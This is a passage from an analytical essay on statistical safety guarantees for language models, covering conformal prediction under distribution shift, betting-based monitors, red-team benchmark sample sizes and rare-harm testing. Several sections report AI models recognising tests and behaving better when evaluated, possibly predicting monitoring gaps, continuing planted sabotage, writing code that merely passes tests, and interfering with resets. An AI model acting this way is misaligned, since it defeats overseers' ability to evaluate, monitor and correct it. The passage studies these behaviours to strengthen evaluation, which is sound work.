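Hu and Su treat the question alone as the input, which makes this a shift in responses. The inputs stay the same, so the usual correction, which gives more weight to calibration questions that are common in deployment, changes nothing. If the input also includes the conversation, this is a shift in inputs, but the attacker decides how they change.

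### Guarantees for automated judges

Developers also calibrate the language models that grade other models' answers. Sheng and colleagues built intervals around such a judge's ratings that were meant to contain the human rating 90% of the time. They randomly split each data set in half 30 times, so calibration and test cases were exchangeable. Coverage was mostly close to 90% for summaries, but on four sets of about 200 reasoning problems, most methods of building the intervals fell short, with coverage as low as 69% when GPT-4o mini was the judge. Moving the ends of the original intervals to the nearest possible ratings brought coverage close to or above 90% in most settings.

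Sheng and colleagues suggest that the reasoning sets were too small. That can't fully explain the results of a correctly applied split conformal method, because a small calibration set makes coverage more variable without lowering its average below the target. Another possible cause is that some methods fitted part of their model to the calibration cases. A developer should check coverage on the original judging task before attributing poor results on a new task to a shift. Thresholds can still fail on new data when the original guarantee holds, and Kotte found that they mostly did on a different data set.

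### Models that can tell a test from real use

A model that recognises tests can behave better in them than in deployment. In February 2026, Anthropic called this possibility the "biggest challenge" for its alignment assessments. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned explicitly about whether it was being trained or tested, at roughly the same rate as Opus 4.5. This moderately affected its behaviour, mainly its willingness to help with misuse or follow harmful instructions.

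The total variation distance between tests and deployment limits how accurately a model can tell them apart. If half the cases are tests and half are real, the best possible accuracy is (1 + distance)/2. If a model is right 90% of the time, the distance is therefore at least 80%, and the bound on risk after the shift becomes useless. Even 51% accuracy implies a distance of at least 2%, which is 200 times a risk target of 1 in 10,000. The model may not act on what it recognises, and the true risk may be no higher, but the coverage guarantee can no longer rule out a much higher risk.

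A model can distinguish testing from deployment even if testers copy their prompts word for word from real users. Its input also includes the developer's instructions, files, and tool results, which the tester doesn't count as part of the prompt, and any of these may look artificial. If the full input had the same distribution in both settings, the model couldn't use it to tell them apart.

Suppose a model causes harm in 2% of the cases it takes to be real and in none of those it takes to be tests. It recognises 95% of tests and mistakes 5% of real cases for tests. The harm rate is then 0.1% in testing (0.05 × 2%) and 1.9% in use (0.95 × 2%). More tests of the same kind would only make the tester more certain of the 0.1% rate.

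Anthropic has tried to measure the effect by suppressing patterns of internal activity linked to recognising a test. With Mythos Preview, this modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse, but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. Anthropic acknowledged that it had no direct evidence that the technique would expose a model that misbehaved only in realistic situations. It also hadn't used the technique in its most realistic tests.

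Mowshowitz doubts that a model's ability to recognise tests only partly undermines the assessments, and argues that it would undermine them much more if the model were dangerously misaligned. A modest effect in a model that is probably well behaved is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in one that has something to hide. Mowshowitz adds that a model might start to behave badly when it is confident that it isn't being tested, or when it has a chance to gain a lot.

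Anthropic's main defence is its data from real internal use, which it considers immune to this problem. That seems right for the use it monitors, but the company also wants to draw conclusions about use it doesn't monitor. It admits that a model with enough awareness of its situation could in principle predict some of the gaps in monitoring. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was unlikely to exploit them, so it treated the gaps much like random misses by the monitor, which amounts to judging that monitored and unmonitored actions are exchangeable.

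A credence can account for the possibility that a model misbehaves only outside tests, but clean test results don't make that possibility less likely. Suppose an assessor starts with a 90% credence that a model is safe, 8% that it misbehaves openly, and 2% that it misbehaves only outside tests. Enough clean results rule out open misbehaviour. The 2% credence then rises slightly, to 2/92, or about 2.2%, because a model that misbehaves only outside tests passes them as reliably as a safe one.

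### Anthropic's argument from continuity

Anthropic also uses experience with earlier models as evidence about new ones. In February 2026, it argued that people had used its earlier models so widely that any model consistently pursuing misaligned goals would probably have given warning signs, and it had seen none. Because Opus 4.6 resembled Opus 4.5 in its training and capabilities, Anthropic concluded that the new model was very unlikely to have such goals either.

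Anthropic similarly argued that the behaviour of past models had not changed in major, safety-relevant ways between internal tests and high-stakes outside use, and that problems seen after release had generally appeared in tests first. For example, Claude Sonnet 3.7's habit of writing code to pass particular tests instead of solving the problem appeared both in internal testing and after release. This is useful evidence against a large shift in ordinary failures between testing and deployment, but Anthropic accepted that the evidence could not by itself rule out models that consistently evade detection.

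Both arguments are exchangeability judgements stated in words, treating a new model or setting as similar enough to earlier ones for the earlier record to apply. The first argument gets little of its force from the number of earlier models. Anthropic lists fewer than 20 Claude models before Opus 4.6. Even if there were 20, and all were free of dangerous goals and exchangeable with the next model, a uniform prior would give the next model a 1 in 22 chance of having such goals, and the 95% upper confidence bound would be 14%. Neither figure supports "very low". If we count only Opus 4.5, the model Anthropic considered most similar, the uniform prior gives a 1 in 3 chance.

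The argument must instead rest on reasons to think that training doesn't produce dangerous goals and that Anthropic would have noticed if it did. Anthropic said that the earlier model must have had similar training and wide use without significant warning signs, and must not be dramatically less capable than the new one. It said it could not use the argument to declare all future models safe in advance. It also noted that sabotage of the training data could change a model's goals even if its capabilities and training methods stayed much the same.

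Within two months, the condition on capability became harder to meet. Mythos Preview was further ahead of Opus 4.6 than earlier models had been of their predecessors, so in April Anthropic gave the continuity argument "less overall weight". It still thought the argument provided some evidence, because the parts of development most relevant to alignment had changed less. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* called the argument weak and took the reduced weight as an admission of this.

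Some test results also counted against assuming that a new model will behave like the last one. When an outside partner set a research task that already contained small acts of sabotage, an early version of Mythos Preview carried the sabotage on over twice as often as Opus 4.6 did. In a business simulation with instructions to maximise profit, an early version was substantially more aggressive than Opus 4.6. Anthropic considered both set-ups too artificial to bear directly on its main threats, but the two models still behaved differently in them.

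Bayesians can discount old evidence by counting each earlier model as less than one observation. At half weight, 20 clean models count as 10, and the chance that the next model has dangerous goals rises from 1 in 22 to 1 in 12. The Clopper–Pearson calculation has no such adjustment, because it treats every case as a full draw from the same distribution. Partial similarity is therefore easier to express as a credence, but someone still has to choose the discount. Anthropic published no figure for the weight it gave the argument in February or April, so readers can't tell how much the larger jump in capability changed its estimate.

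## Whether a guarantee can be repaired after a shift

Statisticians have devised several ways to repair a guarantee when a developer's traffic drifts away from its test set. Each replaces exchangeability with a different assumption. Some still give coverage for the next case, while others control only the average error rate over the long run, or raise an alarm once the error rate is already too high.

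### Weighted conformal prediction

Suppose the company that sorts chatbot messages calibrated its prediction sets on 800 easy messages and 200 hard ones, and hard messages have since grown to half of its traffic. Its calibration set now has too few of them. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for this by giving the calibration cases unequal weights:

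1. Weight each case by its likelihood ratio, which is how common such an input is in deployment divided by how common it was in calibration. A hard message gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and an easy one gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625.
2. Give the new message a weight in the same way, and treat its unknown score as infinitely high.
3. Divide every weight by the total, so that they sum to 1.
4. Go up the sorted scores until the weights passed add up to at least 90%. The score at that point is the threshold.

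With equal weights, this is ordinary split conformal prediction, and the infinite score replaces the "+ 1". The right weights give the sets at least 90% coverage on the new mix of messages, again averaged over calibrations and cases.

This reweighting requires that only the mix of inputs has changed and that the company knows the ratios. The calibration data must also have had some chance of including every kind of message that now arrives, because weights can't make up for a kind it could not have included. Angelopoulos and colleagues apply the same method to a change in the mix of correct answers, with weights that depend on the answer instead of the input.

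Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, with a 90% target and 5,000 random splits of the data. Ordinary prediction intervals had 90.2% coverage when the mix of inputs stayed the same and 82.2% after the researchers changed it. Weighting with the true ratios brought coverage back to 90.8%, but coverage varied more between splits.

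The extra variation arises because unequal weights waste data. A common rule of thumb for how many equally weighted cases the calibration set is worth is

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For the company, this is 1,000²/1,562.5, so its 1,000 messages count as 640. A larger shift reduces the number much further. If one kind of message grows from 0.1% of traffic to 10%, the calibration set will contain about one example, with a weight of 100, and the 1,000 messages will count as about 93. A new message of that kind has 9% of the total weight, all of it on the infinite score. With a 95% target, its prediction set would have to include every category.

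Using the largest ratio alone can exaggerate the loss. In an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), a small group of inputs becomes about 21 times as common and the rest hardly change. Bounds based on the largest ratio reduce the calibration set's effective size by a factor of about 21, while the rule of thumb reduces it by only about a sixth, because so few cases belong to the group.

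### Estimating the weights

Developers rarely know the ratios, but they can estimate them without labels by training a classifier to tell calibration prompts from deployment prompts. If the two sets are equally large and the classifier gives a prompt an 80% chance of coming from deployment, the prompt's weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

Text is so varied that this works badly on raw prompts. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, convert each prompt into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, then train the classifier on those lists. They also replace the new prompt's own weight, which can be very large, with the largest weight in the calibration set. This avoids many useless sets that include every answer and lets a whole batch of prompts share one threshold.

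The guarantee weakens to coverage of at least 90% minus a gap, which depends on how much the score distributions of heavily weighted calibration prompts differ from that of the new prompt. The gap is small if prompts with similar meanings produce similar errors, but without labels from deployment, a developer can't measure the gap or calculate the coverage that remains.

Lin and colleagues tested 16 language models on multiple-choice questions from 17 subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on another, for 272 pairs. With ordinary conformal prediction, every model's coverage fell well below the 90% target on some pairs, and several models fell short on more than half. Weighting raised the median coverage for every model and made shortfalls less common, but did not eliminate them. It helped most where the shortfall was largest, and it made the prediction sets modestly larger. They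 warn against reading the larger sets as a sign that the model has become more reliable.

Another approach is to estimate the loss of coverage directly. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, start from the fact that a classifier scores every possible answer. The true answer's score must lie between the lowest and highest of these scores, so unlabelled deployment cases limit how far the distribution of true scores can have moved. The method then picks weights that make this limit as small as possible. The limit can be loose, and it applies to the coverage gap averaged over all target levels, although they also derive less effective versions for a single level. They accept that no method can guarantee coverage for all possible deployment data.

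*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much harder it can be to certify a system when the weights are unknown. The system issues a certificate only if it can establish that it answers at least a set share of the shifted questions and that at most a set share of those answers are wrong. In 1,024 simulated settings, it issued 583 certificates when it had the true weights, but only 8 when it had to estimate them and allow for the error. None of these certificates was false, whereas a simpler method with no such guarantee broke its limits by a statistically significant margin in 662 settings.

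They also prove that if a developer knows only a maximum for the ratios, no method can work under every shift within that maximum, however much data is available. The developer therefore has to assume something more about the shift. When they tried a real shift, from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about news stories, the system certified nothing.

### Adaptive conformal inference

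Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about the data at all. Their method needs the true answer after each prediction, and uses it to adjust the permitted miss rate for the next one:

next rate = current rate + γ × (target − error)

The error is 1 if the last set missed the true answer and 0 if it didn't, and γ is a small step size. With a target miss rate of 10% and a γ of 0.005, each miss lowers the permitted miss rate by 0.45 percentage points, which makes the next set larger. Each correct set raises it by 0.05 points, so nine correct sets cancel one miss.

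Adding up these steps over T predictions gives an identity:

average error − target = (first permitted rate − final permitted rate) / (γT)

The permitted rate can't go far outside the range from 0 to 1. If it drops below 0, the set includes every answer and can't miss, so the rate rises. If it goes above 1, the set is empty and always misses, so the rate falls. The right-hand side therefore shrinks as T grows. With the settings above, the average error is within 181/T of the target, or 18 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and 1.8 points after 10,000. This holds for any sequence of cases, even one that an attacker chooses.

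The identity limits the total number of errors but not when they occur. Suppose the first 800 sets are all correct. The permitted error rate rises from 10% to 50%, so the sets become small. If the traffic then changes abruptly, the next 112 sets can all be wrong before the permitted rate drops below 0 and forces the method to include every answer. The average error over the 912 predictions is 12.3%, as the identity requires, but users who arrived after the change got 112 wrong sets in a row. A larger γ would shorten the run of errors but make the size of the sets less stable. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) accordingly describes coverage averaged over a stream as a weaker guarantee than the usual one.

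The method often does better than the identity requires. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict how much share prices would move from day to day and tracked coverage over two-year windows. For Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, intervals with a fixed miss rate failed during the 2008 financial crisis, while coverage with the adaptive method stayed as close to 90% as it would with independent errors. They showed this share and three others out of 12 because the fixed method clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method performed well on all 12.

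Meeting the target on average is also poor evidence that a system has adapted well. Opoku and Banahene (2026) prove in *PromptShift-CRC* that the same long-run limit holds for any weighting of past cases, even a useless one. A developer who reports an average error of 10% under this update has mostly confirmed that the update works as designed. Error rates over short periods and set sizes are more informative.

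### Alarms that stay valid at every check

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, explain why an average may not be enough. They imagine a hospital whose contract allows at most 5% of the answers its model releases to fail an automated check. A cluster of failures in the first thousand answers breaches the contract, and good results over the next hundred thousand can't undo that. The hospital therefore needs a guarantee that holds at every moment on its own stream of answers.

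Betting provides one. The earlier tests bet that a system was safe, but a monitor bets that it isn't. It starts with £1 and multiplies its money after each labelled answer by

1 + κ(loss − target)

With a 5% target and a stake κ of 1, a correct answer multiplies the money by 0.95 and a wrong one by 1.95. The monitor sounds the alarm when the money reaches £20. If the chance of a wrong answer never exceeds 5%, the chance of ever reaching that sum is at most 1 in 20, as with the earlier bets. This guarantee is anytime-valid, meaning that it holds however often the developer checks the money and whenever the developer stops. It doesn't require the answers to be exchangeable.

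The 5% limit applies only to false alarms, so a real problem may not trigger the alarm quickly. If the error rate jumps to 20% at the start, the money typically reaches £20 after about 32 answers. At 10%, it takes about 145. At 6%, the money tends to shrink at this stake, and even the best possible stake would need about 3,000 answers. A good record also delays the alarm. After 100 correct answers, the monitor has less than a penny left, and a jump to 20% then takes about 88 answers to detect. Restarting the bet solves this, but the developer must divide the allowance for false alarms among the restarts.

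Labels are usually the bottleneck. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers a day and staff label 1,000 of them, chosen at random. If the error rate rises from 5% to 10%, the 145 labels take about three and a half hours to collect. By then the chatbot has given about 145,000 answers, roughly 14,500 of them wrong.

A monitor can also control what the system releases. Khosravi and Huo run a separate bet for each of 15 confidence thresholds, this time that the threshold is safe. A threshold is certified once its bet succeeds, and the system releases answers at the most permissive certified threshold. With high probability, the error rate among released answers stays below the target plus an allowance that shrinks as more answers are released. This holds at every moment, but only if the risk at a certified threshold stays stable or drifts by no more than a stated amount. A sudden shift would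 break that condition. The guarantee also covers only errors that the automated check can detect.

Every release rule needs some condition of this kind. Kotte gives a short proof for systems that learn whether an answer was right only if they release it. An adversary waits for the first release and makes that answer wrong, so the error rate among released answers is immediately 100%. Kotte concludes that a monitor needs full feedback, which includes labels for the answers it withholds. Full feedback helps because the monitor can learn about a new kind of question before releasing any answers to it. But the adversary can still make the first released answer wrong, since its label arrives only after the release. If any shift is possible, past labels can't guarantee that the next answer will be right.

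### Sixteen transfers between datasets

Kotte compared a fixed threshold, adaptive conformal inference and a monitor with full feedback after an abrupt shift. Kotte calibrated six language models on finding names in news articles, then used them without recalibrating to find names in social media posts and, separately, in Wikipedia. Four models were calibrated on trivia questions and used, also without recalibrating, on questions people had typed into Google. Each of the 16 transfers had a target of at most 10% error among released answers.

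| Method | Transfers that missed the target | What happened in the others |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 14 of 16 | The system released almost nothing |
| Adaptive, at each of seven step sizes | 14 of 16 | The system released almost nothing |
| Monitor with full feedback | 0 of 16 | The system released nothing |

The monitor never broke the target because it found no threshold it could certify in any of the 16 transfers, so it withheld every answer. This was reasonable, since the models' error rates on the new datasets were between 40% and 84% before any answers were withheld. Under Kotte's floor on abstention, even a perfect confidence score would have to withhold between a third and four fifths of the answers to reach a 10% error rate, and the real scores were far from perfect. The same monitor was useful on easier tasks. Under the 10% target, it released 65% of one model's structured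 records, none of them with errors. Under a looser target of 40%, it released 97% of that model's answers on the news articles, with an error rate of 26%.

Adaptation did much better when the shift was gradual. Kotte kept each dataset in its original order, calibrated the models on earlier items and tested them on later ones. The fixed threshold missed its target in 15 of 25 configurations, and the adaptive method missed in only one. In another test, Kotte made difficult cases up to three times as common. The fixed threshold's miss rate rose from 8% to 56%, while the adaptive method's stayed below 12%.

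Kotte's explanation is that adaptation can find a better threshold only if one exists. After a gradual shift, a threshold that meets the target probably still exists close to the old one, and feedback can guide the system to it. After the transfers, the only thresholds that met the target released almost nothing. Reweighting the calibration data wouldn't have helped either, because the floor applies to every method. Kotte's explanation can't be complete, because error rates on the original news and trivia datasets averaged 36% and 44%, also well above 10%. The gradual shifts may also have preserved more of the relationship between a model's confidence and its errors.

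Kotte's printed update for the adaptive method also moves the threshold in the wrong direction. It copies the form of Gibbs and Candès' rule, which lowers a number when there are too many errors. Lowering that number makes the sets larger and safer in their method, but in Kotte's the number is a confidence threshold, and lowering it releases more answers. The transfer results fit this mistake. In half of the runs at the main step size, the adaptive method withheld no more than about 10% of answers, although at least 40% were wrong, and it withheld even less with larger steps. But a rule that works backwards should not have cut misses from 60% to 4%, so the code for the gradual shifts may have differed from the printed rule.

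Reversing the sign of the update would probably not have made the transfers succeed. The update tracks wrong answers as a share of all questions and counts withheld answers as harmless. If half of a model's answers are wrong and its confidence score is uninformative, a correct version would release 20% of the answers. Wrong answers would then make up 10% of all questions, as intended, but half of the answers users saw would still be wrong. Because the tested version had the wrong sign, its 14 misses are weak evidence about adaptive conformal inference as Gibbs and Candès designed it, but their design would also fail because of the floor.

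### When the developer causes the shift

A developer that updates its model can often calculate exactly how the model's responses change. The old and new versions each give a probability to any answer, so the developer can compute the likelihood ratio directly. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this ratio to decide how far a new version may depart from an old one that is known to be safe. A policy here means the probabilities with which a model chooses its answers or actions.

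1. Collect answers from the safe policy and record the loss from each.
2. Choose a cap, β. A controlled policy gives each answer either the new model's probability or β times the safe model's probability, whichever is lower, and rescales the results to add up to 1.
3. Estimate the controlled policy's risk by weighting each recorded loss by how much more or less likely that answer has become. As in conformal risk control, count the next loss as the largest possible.
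4. Start with a very small β, which reproduces the safe policy, and raise it until the estimated risk exceeds the target. Use the last value that passed.

For example, suppose a model can give cautious answers, which cause harm 0.5% of the time, or bold answers, which cause harm 10% of the time. The old version gives bold answers to 5% of questions, for a total risk of about 1%. The new version gives them to 60%, for a total risk of 6.2%. If the developer will accept a risk of up to 2%, the right cap is 1.5, at which the controlled policy gives bold answers to about 16% of questions. With a limited number of recorded answers, the method would usually stop at a lower cap.

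The expected loss on the next action is then at most the target plus an allowance for instability, which depends on how much the chosen cap would move if one calibration case changed. This allowance can matter when the target is low. For example, if losses run from 0 to 1, the target is 2%, and changing one case would move the cap by 1% on average, the limit on expected loss is almost 3%.

Instead of exchangeability, the method requires that the safe policy meets the target, that users keep sending the same kinds of prompt, and that each answer has the same effects as before. The second condition fails if people respond to a more capable model by giving it harder or riskier tasks. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that the developer may then need to recalibrate or accept some excess risk. They also have to approximate the weights, because the exact ones take too long to compute.

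Long answers are also difficult because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the new version makes each of 500 tokens just 1% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 145 times as likely. Two versions that behave almost identically can therefore have extreme probability ratios, so the method may permit very little change.

In one experiment, a small language model designed sequences that had to satisfy constraints, as a protein must. Without the method, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke them. The method kept this rate near the chosen limit, and moderate limits led to slightly better designs because the model wasted fewer attempts. But those limits were above 60%, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the method would perform at the lower limits a safety case needs.

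### Fresh calibration data from deployment

The most direct repair is to label some deployment cases and recalibrate on them. This can handle changes in inputs, answers and the model's responses together, even if nobody knows which changed.

The guarantee is strongest when the developer can wait until all the data has arrived before setting the threshold. Suppose a company has to sort 100,000 archived messages. It can label 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and use them to set the threshold for the other 99,000. Random selection makes the labelled and unlabelled messages exchangeable, however much the messages changed while the archive was growing. The coverage guarantee then needs no assumption about shift, although the labels must be correct.

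A random sample of a live chatbot's July traffic supports a guarantee for the rest of July, but users have already seen July's answers by the time the labels are ready. Applying the threshold in August assumes that August's traffic resembles July's. More frequent calibration makes this assumption easier to defend, but each round then has fewer labels. By the rule of three, a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.1% on the error rate would require about 3,000 error-free cases in every round.

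Keeping old cases in the calibration set reduces the number of new labels needed but mixes in outdated traffic. To avoid choosing a cut-off date, Opoku and Banahene gave more weight to past prompts that resembled the current one, and relied on the most recent prompts when none did. On streams of real model outputs, their method performed about as well as a middling choice of cut-off. An existing method that adjusts its own step size matched or beat it in most settings, so the more elaborate weighting brought little benefit.

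A developer can also replay real usage before releasing a new version, by running that version on prompts that users sent to the old one. This removes the difference between what test writers imagine and what users ask. It works best for the first message of a conversation, because later messages respond to the old version's answers, and users might have written something else after different answers. Recorded tool results have the same limitation, because the new version may take an action whose result nobody recorded. Replay also can't include requests that people will make only after they discover what the new version can do. A bound from replayed cases therefore holds for the new version on old conversations, and extending it to new conversations requires a further judgement.

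### Which repairs protect the next case

The table compares what a developer has to assume with what it gets in return.

| Repair | What replaces exchangeability | Labels from deployment | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting with known ratios | Only the mix of inputs has changed | None | Coverage for the next case |
| Weighting with estimated ratios | Similar prompts produce similar errors | None | Coverage minus an unknown gap |
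| Adaptive conformal inference | Nothing | After every prediction | A long-run average |
| Betting alarm | Nothing | A steady supply | An alarm that is rarely false |
| Conformal policy control | Only the developer's policy has changed | None from the new policy | A limit on expected loss for the next action |
| Random sample of a finished batch | Random selection | The sample | Coverage for the rest of the batch |
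| Recalibration on recent traffic | Traffic stays as it was in the sample | The sample | Coverage for the next case until traffic changes |

The two repairs that assume nothing about the data do not guarantee coverage for the next case. The others can, but all of them except random sampling within a batch rely on a belief about how the world has changed.

If a developer is 90% sure that only the mix of inputs has changed, and it knows the new mix, weighted sets with 95% coverage support a credence of at least 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%, that the next set contains the right answer. Labelled cases from deployment can raise the 90% because they show whether the same kinds of input still have the same answers, which more calibration data from before the shift can't do.

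## Whether testing can reach rare and catastrophic harms

Even if deployment matches testing exactly, a test can be too small to reveal a rare harm, because each tenfold drop in the tolerated rate requires ten times as many test cases without harm. Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed, when aviation authorities wanted critical systems to fail less than once in a billion hours.

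### The 1993 results for software

Two papers published in 1993 showed how far testing falls short of such targets. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a program whose chance of failing on a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. A program that just meets this target would run for an average of ten billion hours, or about 1.1 million years, before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

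Butler and Finelli also considered whether developers could predict reliability from how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs. In one of six programs they examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but the last of those bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the time needed to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

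Testing is more practical for a system that receives inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test. If it receives one input a day in use and ten a second in testing, the 1.1 million years fall to 1.3 years. Chatbot developers can also speed up testing by running many copies at once. But a popular chatbot answers millions of prompts a day, so its harm rate per prompt has to be very low to keep the total harm small.

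Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what someone should believe after a long run without failure. If the person starts with a flat prior over failure rates and sees t clean hours, the chance of at least s more is

t / (t + s)

After t clean hours, the chance of another t clean hours is therefore 50%, just as 520 clean prompts gave about a 50% chance of 520 more. A 50% chance of a billion clean hours requires observing a billion clean hours first.

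A more informative prior may not help much. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer wants to be 50% confident that a program will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000. The observer has to start with a credence of 45.8%, which the clean test raises to 50%. They conclude that anyone who believes in a million-hour system after such a short test must have believed in it already.

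That conclusion depends on their choice of prior, which spreads belief smoothly over the possible failure rates. As with the 520 prompts, a clean test is far more persuasive to someone who expects a faulty program to fail often. An observer who gives 10% credence to a program that practically never fails, and 90% to one that fails every 100 hours on average, is 99.96% sure of the first after the clean test. But that observer has already ruled out a program that fails every 10,000 hours, and doing so requires evidence from outside the test.

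### What a clean red-team result is worth

Kaur applies similar arithmetic to benchmarks of adversarial prompts. The analysis compares two hypotheses. Either the model is risky, with a harm rate of p, or it is acceptable, with a lower rate of rp. The likelihood ratio for a clean result on n independent prompts is the chance of that result if the model is risky, divided by its chance if the model is acceptable:

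Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n

Multiplying the prior odds that the model is risky by Λ gives the odds after the test. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.5 halves them. Kaur usually sets r to one half, so the acceptable model causes harm half as often as the risky one.

StrongREJECT, a widely used benchmark, has 313 prompts. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 passes all of them with probability 0.999^313, or 73.1%. A model with half that rate passes them all 85.5% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.731/0.855, or about 0.855, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely should lower their credence in the higher one from 50% to only 46% after seeing a model pass every prompt.

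For small rates, the number of clean prompts needed to bring the ratio down to a chosen value τ is about

n ≈ ln(1/τ) / (p(1 − r))

Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as a rough limit on what is feasible. With τ and r both at one half, that many prompts can double the odds of safety only if p is at least

0.693 / (100,000 × 0.5) ≈ 0.000014

or about 1.4 in 100,000. Below that rate, both models so often pass that a clean result barely distinguishes them. Changing the acceptable rate doesn't help much. Even if the acceptable model never caused harm, the limit would fall only to about 0.7 in 100,000.

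The table gives Kaur's sample sizes, with r at one half.

| What the clean test must achieve | Harm rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double the odds of safety | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Give a risky model less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Multiply the odds of safety by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
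| Multiply the odds of safety by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Benchmarks do well on common harms. If the risky model's rate is 1%, a clean run of 520 prompts multiplies the odds of safety by nearly 14. The first column supports Kaur's objection to the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless.

The ratio the developer needs depends on the prior and on how bad each mistake would be. If releasing a risky model would be 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, the developer should release the model only if the odds that it is risky are at most 1 to 100. Reaching those odds from even prior odds takes 9,204 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. A developer who starts with a 10% credence that the model is risky needs about 4,800. A regulator who accepts that 10% prior therefore also accepts a test about half the size.

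### Tests that separate safe models from unsafe ones

A randomly chosen prompt provides little evidence about a rare harm because safe and unsafe models both nearly always pass it. A test that usually separates unsafe models from safe ones can provide much more evidence per trial. In Kaur's illustration, a red-team campaign elicits the harm from 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign finds no harm, the odds that the model is safe rise by a factor of 0.9/0.1, or 9. The passive benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. Three independent campaigns that find no harm multiply the odds by 729.

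A high success rate against risky models isn't enough. If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, each failure multiplies the odds of safety by only 1.5. Five failures multiply them by 7.6, less than a single failure of the sharper campaign does.

A developer who uses this method has to count trials correctly and measure the success rates for both risky and acceptable models. An expert who sends 100 prompts, adapting each one to the last answer, has run one trial. To measure how often a campaign catches risky models, the developer needs a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. The measured rate will be too optimistic if the model under test detects the test and suppresses the capability while the reference model does not. The rate for acceptable models is even harder to measure, because the developer first has to know that they are acceptable.

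Dividing a dangerous task into stages can also reduce the number of trials needed. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues tested two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models on a task with four milestones. They ran each model ten times from a prepared starting point for each milestone, without guidance, and every run failed. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculated that ten failures at each milestone give a 97.5% upper bound of about 1 in 16,600 on the chance of passing all four in a row, if attempts at different milestones are independent. Forty failures at the complete task would give a bound of only 1 in 11, and it would take about 61,000 failures to reach 1 in 16,600.

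But an agent may get many attempts. If each failure sends it back to the beginning, the record supports a bound of 1% on its chance of finishing the task for up to 185 attempts at individual milestones. If it keeps its progress after a failure, the bound holds for up to ten attempts.

These bounds assume that, whatever happened earlier, the agent never has a better chance of passing a milestone in deployment than it had from the prepared starting point. A single cause that affects several milestones can break this assumption. Suppose the agent passes every milestone if a user supplies a missing piece of knowledge and none otherwise, and one user in 100 supplies it. The chance of passing two milestones is then 1 in 100, rather than the 1 in 10,000 given by multiplying the separate chances. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note that the audit doesn't test this assumption, and that earlier research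 found milestone methods can understate an agent's success on the complete task.

### How small rates add up

Agents take many actions, so a small failure rate per action can become a large one over a deployment. If each of n actions independently fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each action has a 0.5% chance of failure, 1,000 independent actions have a 99.3% chance of at least one failure. To keep that chance below 1%, the failure rate per action has to be below about 1 in 100,000, and showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 actions without a failure. A developer could instead test 299 runs of 1,000 actions each and see no failures. This takes about as much work, but the conclusion is safer because it requires only the runs to be independent, not the actions within them.

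If failures are not independent, an average failure rate of 0.5% per action barely constrains the chance that a run of 1,000 actions contains a failure. That chance is 0.5% if one run in 200 fails at every action and the others never fail, but 100% if every run contains exactly five failures.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats the calculation that assumes independent errors as only a baseline, since one error often leads to others. In one set of coding tasks, GPT-4's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Harder tasks may explain part of that difference. An agent that notices its errors can also recover from them. If an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of causing a serious failure at each step and a 45% chance of being fixed, one error in ten eventually causes a serious failure.

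Some kinds of harm require several bad actions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) uses this to argue that an AI agent with a low error rate is unlikely to sabotage research. At an error rate of 0.5% per action, an agent makes an average of five errors in a run of 1,000 actions. If sabotage takes 15 errors, and errors are independent, the chance of sabotage is about 0.02%. But if the agent misbehaves at every step in one run out of 200, the average error rate is the same and the chance of sabotage is 0.5%, more than 20 times as high. The sketch also proposes resetting the agent and its data centre regularly so that errors can't build up, but acknowledges that the agent might interfere with the resets.

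### Forecasting beyond the sample

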